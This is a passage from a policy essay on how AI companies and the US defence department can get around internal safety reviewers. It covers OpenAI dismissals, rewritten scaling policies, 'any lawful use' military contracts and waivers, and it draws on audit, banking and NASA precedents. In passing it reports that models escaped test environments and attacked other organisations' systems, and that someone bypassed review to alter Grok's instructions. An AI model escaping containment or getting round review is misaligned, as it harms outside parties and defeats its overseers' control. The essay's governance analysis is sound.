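- No public evidence settles the motive.
- None of the three is known to have been a certifier or to have refused to approve a release.

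The last of these matters most here. If the researchers are entirely right, this was retaliation against safety staff, which is bad, but nobody who was removed had blocked a launch.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employers have decent reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, and the cautious response is to talk less to outside evaluators. The researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid. This is plausible, but the researchers have a grievance and there is no independent survey. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that by the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep the pause on models until independent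 oversight existed.

### Changing the standard

A company can avoid having to overrule its safety reviewers by rewriting the standard they apply. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards. A model with Critical abilities could in principle have passed if its safeguards were good enough, so the September 2026 release did not necessarily break the 2023 rule. It looks like a plain breach if the rule is read as Sherwood News described it in 2024, as a promise not to release any model that scored high or critical.

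The April 2025 version replaced the score after safeguards with a looser judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also introduced the clause on adjusting safeguards after a rival releases an unprotected model. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the risk to the public, so its own safeguards could prevent less of the harm.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but once several companies adopt such a clause, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them, and each could truthfully say that it was responding to another company. OpenAI's conditions limit this risk, particularly the promise to stay more protective than the other developer. The clause should also be of little use to whichever company is ahead, because that company has no rival's model to cite.

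Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training or deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests had given ambiguous results about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a company could hardly meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

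These are serious reasons, and Anthropic gave them in public. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing. Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the promise in 2023. Their progress can now be used as an argument against a Responsible Scaling Officer who wants to stop a model.

Timing can help an outsider judge such changes. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer had to cover theft by certain sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The narrower rule may well have been more realistic, since stopping a skilled employee with privileged access is extremely hard. But a change so close to a launch deserves more explanation than one made when no launch is near. No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic had refused,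 or would have refused, to certify the model under the earlier wording, and there is likewise no public evidence of such a refusal behind the February 2026 rewrite.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Much less is known about reviews at the other large developers. They may have had fewer failures, or fewer of their employees may have spoken to reporters. According to the Times report, Google and Meta, like Anthropic, have disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. No public evidence connects those escapes to an ignored reviewer.

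Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a model card in April. If Google's account is right, it delayed the report but did not skip the review. The example still shows that calling a release "experimental" can delay the safety report even when anyone can use the model.

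At Meta the problem was the standard itself. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of the company's internal rules for what its chatbots could say, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The certifiers, who included legal, public policy and engineering staff and Meta's chief ethicist, had approved the rules. An engineer checking a chatbot against them would therefore have passed one that had such conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

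NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta also planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and other risks to users. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said that people would still review new or complicated issues and that it was automating only low-risk decisions. This could free reviewers for the hard cases, but the team deploying the product would supply the facts that determine whether a person reviews it.

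In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the instructions that shape Grok's answers. It promised new controls to stop employees making such changes without review. xAI never named the person, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a rogue engineer or somebody with the authority to ignore the process. In either case, the review depended on people choosing to submit their changes.

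Some of the better examples of reviews that worked also come from Google and Microsoft. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had turned down a financial company that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. After weeks of discussion, an internal committee concluded that the system could reproduce racial and gender bias. Google also blocked features for reading people's emotions. Microsoft's reviewers restricted a product that imitates voices because it could be used to make deepfakes. Reuters got these accounts largely from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had an interest in telling them. Still, Google gave up revenue by refusing the lending project, which had a paying customer.

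### Which ways round a certifier the record shows

The table takes the six ways in which leaders can get past a certifier and gives the closest case for each.

| Way round | Closest case | Why the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule the refusal | OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers had doubts but are not known to have refused |
| Ask another signer | No well-documented case | – |
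| Press the certifier | OpenAI executives' answer to the warnings about testing | The employees are not known to have had a sign-off to give |
| Declare the review unnecessary | Altman's reported claim about the legal department | Murati checked and sent the model to review |
| Change the standard | Anthropic's revisions of May 2025 and February 2026; OpenAI's clause of April 2025 | No known refusal came before the changes |
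| Remove the certifier | OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 | The researchers are not known to have been certifiers, and the reasons are disputed |

None of these cases is a clear example of a chief executive openly overruling a formal refusal, although OpenAI's rules plainly allow it. This may never have happened, reviewers may rarely refuse when they know that leadership can overrule them, or companies may keep refusals private. The public record doesn't show which of these is true, and they have very different implications for how much to trust an approval.

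Some cases do not fit any of the six methods on the list. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and somebody at xAI changed Grok without submitting the change for review. Altman reportedly told directors that the safety board had approved features that it had not approved. The six methods are ways for leaders to deal with the certifier's answer, but it can be simpler to go ahead without asking, or to tell the people in charge that the answer was yes.

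## Military AI contracts that rely on the customer's own legal review

When a company sells an AI model for "any lawful use", the customer can in practice use it for anything the customer's own lawyers certify as lawful. The vendor takes no part in that certification and may never hear of it.

Suppose the invented company sells its model to a defence ministry on these terms. An intelligence unit wants the model to search the location records of a million citizens, which the unit has bought from a data broker. A ministry lawyer writes two pages concluding that the search is lawful, and the unit goes ahead. The company's head of safety cannot refuse, because nobody asks for the company's approval. If the lawyer is wrong, the ministry has broken the contract, but the company would have to discover the breach and prove it.

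In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). In the same memo, he also told the department to use models free from vendor usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract*.

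### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and could not see the defence department's prompts or alter a model after delivering it.

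In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. As an example of the legal gap, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it "actually isn't illegal" for the government to buy commercial data and analyse it with AI, as reported in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*.

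On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. He formalised it on 3 March under two laws.

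The department's main complaint was about control during operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military decisions. He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to ask a supplier for permission during an attack. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department he had no objection to it.

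### OpenAI's agreement and its March amendments

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published contract language is looser. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements", and established safety protocols. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the bar does not apply where no rule requires such control.

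After public criticism, OpenAI announced additional contract language on 2 March. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", a ban that includes deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

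The amendment largely addressed Amodei's example, but it has gaps. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" may exclude information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task. She also reads the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", as leaving interpretation to the department. A former CIA lawyer adds in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* (In re Arkansas) that "U.S. persons and nationals" excludes undocumented immigrants and temporary visitors.

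OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023. But the permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes" has no date, as *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, points out. OpenAI has not published the rest of the contract, which might settle the question. The question could soon matter, because the department is revising the directive after a memorandum that Trump signed in June, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report.

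### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the first. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the law it had used concerned sabotage by adversaries. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

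On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. The department had accepted that Anthropic could not access a model after delivery, but the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges also found it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the grounds that the law does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

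On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the second designation stands. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

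Other vendors now have reason to worry about placing any restrictions on how customers use their products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling could let the government exclude any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

An "any lawful use" contract with the Department of Defense is only as strict as the department's reviews of itself. The best-known review is in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

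Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They verify, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

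One official's refusal to approve a weapon would be binding, except that the deputy secretary can waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four reviewing officials may request the waiver, so if one refuses approval, another can ask the deputy secretary to bypass the refusal. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require anyone to inform the public or Congress. Congress has asked for reports on autonomous weapons through its defence legislation, so its committees may learn of a waiver anyway.

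Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the review's waiver a significant loophole. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* took the opposite view, saying the review was so demanding that no part of the department had tried to pass it. In 2019 a spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that this may have been because either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the department had granted waivers.

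For language models, the directive's scope probably matters more than its waiver. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It also exempts from the senior review semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets in the American campaign against Iran. The senior review probably does not apply when an officer chooses targets from a model's list, even if the officer spends very little time on each one.

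### Legal reviews and the board that waives

Directive 3000.09 also requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The lawyers check it against American and international law, particularly the law of war. The deputy secretary's waiver leaves this duty in place but removes the senior officials' check that the review has been done. A weapon review also gives little indication of how a unit will use a general-purpose model, which can write both logistics plans and target lists. The lawyers work for the department, and Hegseth replaced the officers who led the services' legal branches in February 2025.

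Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo created a way around other reviews, a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists what the memo calls "blockers", including testing and certification, contracting rules, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals a computer system needs before use). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* says the team sits in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering and can take disputes to the deputy secretary.

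That under secretary is Michael. The memo makes his office responsible for putting "any lawful use" into contracts, and he receives monthly figures on how quickly the department deploys AI. He is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. There is very little separation between these roles, because the office that benefits from faster deployment can also waive the tests that delay it. It is unclear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09. The directive is not a statute, but it says only the deputy secretary can waive it.

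The board has a reasonable purpose, since some of these approvals take months and repeat another office's work. But Tillipman, in *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the memo makes oversight a negotiable exception instead of the baseline, while the department is losing the staff who could judge when oversight can safely be waived.

In an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, examined 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials on four projects reported requirements that did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small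 and some projects were at an early stage, but outside evidence about the reviews is rare.

| Review or standard | Who can waive it | Who outside is told |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | Nobody, under the directive |
| Legal review of weapons | Directive 3000.09's waiver does not cover it, but the department can amend the directive | Nobody, under the directive |
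| Testing, certification and other rules not in statute | Barrier Removal Board | No known duty to tell anyone |
| Responsible AI principles | They are guidance, so a project needs no waiver | Nobody routinely; the watchdog when it investigates |

None of these reviews gives the vendor a right to know about a waiver. OpenAI's contract says that AI in weapons must undergo rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09, but OpenAI might not know if the department waived some of that testing.

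### Waivers in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have a similar power to waive safeguards, but they must document its use more fully. Memorandum M-25-21, the current policy from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to follow minimum practices, such as testing before deployment and human oversight, for "high-impact" AI that affects people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use after deciding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB, which also answers to the president but is outside the agency that wants to use the system.

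MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons, and cannot waive laws or government-wide policy. A contract that relied on that list would therefore depend on one official not waiving it.

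The "any lawful use" term may also spread to civilian contracts. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies.

### Should a vendor have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The principle behind his objection is sound. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A supplier also knows much less about an operation than a commander does.

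Conditions that a company sets before a sale differ from a veto over a decision. A government that dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere, and Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to do so. Contractors routinely restrict government use, as Tillipman writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* When an agency buys commercial software, the vendor's usual terms are the starting point. The term "veto" fits better when the customer cannot easily replace the product. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic withdrew it.

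The opposing argument is that a limit is weak if the customer interprets it and can rewrite it. The former CIA lawyer explains that a use that is only arguably illegal would not breach a promise to stay within the law, and that few national security questions reach a court that could settle them. The surveillance programme that President Bush renewed in 2004 had run for over two years on legal opinions that misdescribed it. If a contract refers to department policy, the department can also change that policy.

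Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that people cannot distrust the government's reading of the law and also believe that Anthropic's contractual limits would have held. The Decoder answers that explicit exclusions leave less room for interpretation. Anthropic's wording was better because a department lawyer would have had to argue that a programme was not mass surveillance, which is often harder than arguing that it is lawful. But that lawyer would still have certified the use, and Anthropic could not have seen what the department was doing.

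### Technical safeguards and cleared staff

OpenAI's strongest reply to its critics concerns its technical controls. The company runs the model on its own cloud servers and says it has full discretion over its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check how people use the model). A classifier can block a request before any harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit comes months or years later. If OpenAI does control the safety stack, that control is much closer to a binding refusal than anything in Anthropic's contract.

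The published terms do not specify whether "all lawful purposes" or the safety stack prevails if OpenAI blocks a use that the department considers lawful. Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would expect OpenAI to remove the block. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman telling OpenAI's staff that he hopes good models will encourage the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman is describing bargaining power, which would shrink as soon as a rival offered an equally good model with fewer restrictions.

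The appeals court's ruling weakens OpenAI's position further. The judges held that Anthropic could be a supply chain risk because it shaped Claude through training, even though it could not alter the model after delivery. OpenAI can change its classifiers while the department is using the system, so it looks like a clearer case of a supplier that can deny a product's function. The department accepted this arrangement and may be content with it, but OpenAI would have to weigh the risk of the same designation before blocking anything important.

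A classifier also has access only to requests and answers, not to what the customer does with them. An analyst could ask for a summary of a thousand messages without saying who wrote them or why the summary was needed. OpenAI argues that running its models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on board, but a drone with a data link could take its instructions from a model on a server.

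OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". They might recognise a troubling project that software misses and could warn the company early. But OpenAI has not said whether these staff see every use or have the authority to stop one. Secrecy rules could also prevent them from telling colleagues without clearances, including the executives who would have to decide whether to end the contract. An expert consulted for a guest post on Astral Codex Ten doubted that the department would give the cleared staff a meaningful role in sensitive work.

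OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract, but that would happen after the use it objected to. The former CIA lawyer suggests that the vendor examine each new kind of use beforehand, so that it may withdraw its product from bad ones. Commanders would then avoid a telephone call in the middle of an operation, because the argument would take place before anyone relied on the model for that purpose. The vendor would also have a say over uses that the department considers lawful, which Hegseth's memo was written to prevent.

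## Choosing and protecting the certifier

OpenAI's contract relies on the judgement of lawyers whom the US defence department appoints and can replace. Designers of any internal certification have to deal with the same weakness. They must decide who appoints and pays the certifier, who can dismiss them and on what grounds, who they report to, who sets their budget and what they are allowed to see. Leaders can apply pressure through any of these. A head of safety whom nobody can dismiss will still struggle to refuse a release if the product division can cut the safety team to two people.

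### Who appoints

Chief executives usually appoint their own heads of safety, which helps because people tend to listen to advisers they chose. But a chief executive can choose somebody agreeable and never need to overrule them, and outsiders will see only a long run of approvals.

A board committee can make the appointment instead, or at least approve it. This costs little and makes the certifier slower to replace, though directors will often depend on the chief executive for a list of candidates. Some industries also involve a regulator. British banks need their supervisor's approval before a chief risk officer can take up the post. This should keep out plainly unqualified candidates, but it probably does less to keep out those who would go along with management.

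A company could also take the less familiar option of keeping a pool of qualified reviewers and picking one at random for each release, so that nobody could steer a doubtful model towards the most lenient reviewer. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them.

### Who pays: the Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the state regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants paid about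 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, they put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

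Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant a random auditor, whom it had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then went back unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of the study, engineers also back-checked some of the plants still under the old rules, so that the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

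Much of what auditors reported under the old system was false. They reported that 73 per cent of plants were just inside the limit for particulates (the small particles in chimney smoke), with readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance across all pollutants fell by about 80 per cent.

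Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules in the same season, and they reported higher pollution at the plants to which they had been randomly assigned. Better auditors therefore cannot explain the result, because the same firms became more honest when somebody other than the plant chose and paid them. This matters when designing a certification because organisations often respond to a bad sign-off by looking for a more honest signer.

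About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' own research centre, gives the fall as 28 per cent. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant was less than one and a half times over the limit, and in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit.

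### How much a pass was worth

A person reading an audit report wants to know how likely it is that a plant that passed is within the limit. For particulates under the old system, the back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over the limit, while the auditors reported 7 per cent. If the auditors were right about every plant they failed, then out of 100 plants, 7 offenders failed and the other 52 were among the 93 that passed. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a plant was in breach from 59 per cent to 56 per cent.

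That is the most favourable reading of the old system. If all 7 plants the auditors failed had in fact complied, all 59 offenders would have been among the 93 plants that passed, making up 63 per cent of them.

The researchers' combined results for all eight pollutants allow the same calculation for the reformed audits. These figures count individual readings, about seven per plant, rather than plants.

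| | Old audits, particulates | Old audits, all pollutants | Reformed audits, all pollutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit according to back-checks | 59% | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit according to auditors | 7% | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Passes that were really over the limit | 56% | 34.1% | 8.1% |

Under the new rules, a pass cut the chance of a breach from 38.5 per cent to about 8 per cent, which makes it worth having.

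The calculation treats the back-check readings as the true emissions at the time of the audit, although emissions can change between two visits. The back-checked plants under the old rules were not a random sample either, because the researchers favoured plants whose auditors worked in both groups. The calculation also assumes that auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, which cannot be quite right. For air pollutants, the reformed auditors reported about 30 per cent of readings over the limit, while the back-checks found 27 per cent. If one in ten of all the breaches they reported was mistaken, the 8 per cent becomes 13 per cent, which is still far better than 34 per cent.

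### What carries over to a company

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package and could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent readings, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. Reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers might eventually have colluded.

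The state adopted random assignment everywhere in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom. National rules followed in August 2025. They also assign auditors at random, which protects the auditors' honesty. But if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, as long as the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, written by two law students for Law and Other Things, argues that this reduces the audits to advice.

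J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* suggests that adapted versions of the reforms would work in other audit systems. That seems reasonable for financial audits or factory inspections, but an AI company is a harder case. A second engineer can measure chimney smoke again in an afternoon, whereas two competent people can run different tests on a model and disagree in good faith about whether it is dangerous. The company's certifier is also an employee, so paying them from a central fund instead of the product division's budget would not make them independent of the company.

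A board can still fix the certifier's salary and avoid tying bonuses to release dates or revenue. Shares are harder to deal with because at an AI company they may be worth far more than the salary, they rise when a release goes well, and an employee who leaves usually forfeits any that have not yet vested. The company could pay the certifier in cash, or let the shares vest on schedule even after a dismissal. It should not pay per refusal, which would give the certifier a reason to refuse releases that should be approved. The bonus in Gujarat rewarded accuracy whatever the reading, and a company can copy that only if somebody rechecks a sample of the certifier's decisions.

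### Who can dismiss the certifier, and on what grounds

European law has a detailed model of a protected internal reviewer, the data protection officer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires one in public bodies and in companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer is often an ordinary employee, who advises on the law, monitors whether the organisation follows it and deals with the regulator, but cannot forbid anything.

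The protection is still strong. Employers may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. Employers must provide the resources the officer needs and access to the data and the systems that process it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may hold another post if it does not create a conflict of interest.

The phrase "for performing his tasks" weakens the GDPR's protection, because an employer who wants to be rid of an officer can give some other reason, such as a reorganisation, and leave the officer to prove the real one. German law addresses this by allowing a company to dismiss a data protection officer it is legally required to appoint only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to end the contract without notice. The protection from being fired continues for a year after the officer leaves the role.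 In *Leistritz* (2022), where a company had dismissed its officer because it was outsourcing the work, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR allows Germany to give officers this extra protection.

The Court set a limit the following year in *X-FAB Dresden*. The chair of a German chipmaker's works council, the elected body that represents staff, also became the group's data protection officer in 2015. The companies removed him as officer in December 2017 at the request of the state data protection authority, which thought the two posts incompatible. He sued. The Court ruled in February 2023 that a country may require just cause for removing an officer, but may not use that rule to protect an officer who lacks the necessary qualifications or has a conflict of interest. It found that a conflict exists when the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation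 processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then held that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with the role, and upheld the removal.

The ruling gives designers a test: nobody should certify decisions they help to make. At the invented company, a head of safety who also sets the release schedule would fail this test, as would an engineer who designed the safeguards under review. The case also shows that somebody must be able to remove a certifier for good reasons, because people will soon stop defending a protection that covers incompetence.

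A company can write most of this into its own rules without waiting for a law. The chief executive could propose dismissing the certifier, but a board committee would decide after hearing the certifier, and would record its reasons. The same rule should cover transfers and reorganisations that abolish the post. A fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps five years would remove the pressure that OpenAI's one-year terms put on members of its Safety Advisory Group. Companies also need a way to act quickly if they suspect the certifier of, say, leaking model weights. They could suspend the certifier on full pay and give the job to a deputy the committee had named in advance.

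### To whom the certifier reports

The most relevant evidence on rank and reporting lines comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Higher-scoring banks were also less exposed to extreme losses over the whole period from 1995 to 2010.

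This is encouraging, but it is a correlation. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, so the board's caution could explain both. Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks, but no statistical adjustment can fully rule out a change in a bank's attitude that affected both the officer's power and the bank's lending. The score also combines several features, so it cannot show whether a seat among the top executives matters more than an active committee.

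Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better returns during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. This too is a correlation, and shareholders' returns are only a rough guide to safety.

There is still a case for having the certifier report to the chief executive, who can delay a launch or find more engineers the same afternoon, whereas directors may not meet for a month. The certifier should probably report to both, taking daily business to the chief executive and having a direct line to a board committee. The committee should meet the certifier without other executives present, on dates fixed in advance. If the certifier has to ask for a private meeting, the request will seem like an accusation, and many people will put it off.

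### Who sets the budget: NASA after Columbia

NASA had to redesign its safety oversight after a second shuttle disaster. Columbia broke apart during its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged a wing at launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had not obtained them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority that would own the safety requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The board said NASA headquarters should fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule.

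NASA's eventual version has separate reporting chains for engineering, safety and health. Their members work alongside the programmes, but programme budgets do not pay their salaries, and they answer to their own superiors, up to the head of the agency. A programme manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs their agreement. NASA also created a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can have the dispute written up, including the facts both sides accept and each side's position. The dispute then goes to the next level of management, and can go as far as the head of the agency.

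An early test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might come loose again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway and explained his reasons in public. The two officials put their objection on the record but did not appeal, since the astronauts could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Although Griffin overruled the safety chief, this was a large improvement on 1986, when the senior officials responsible for launching Challenger did not know that engineers had objected.

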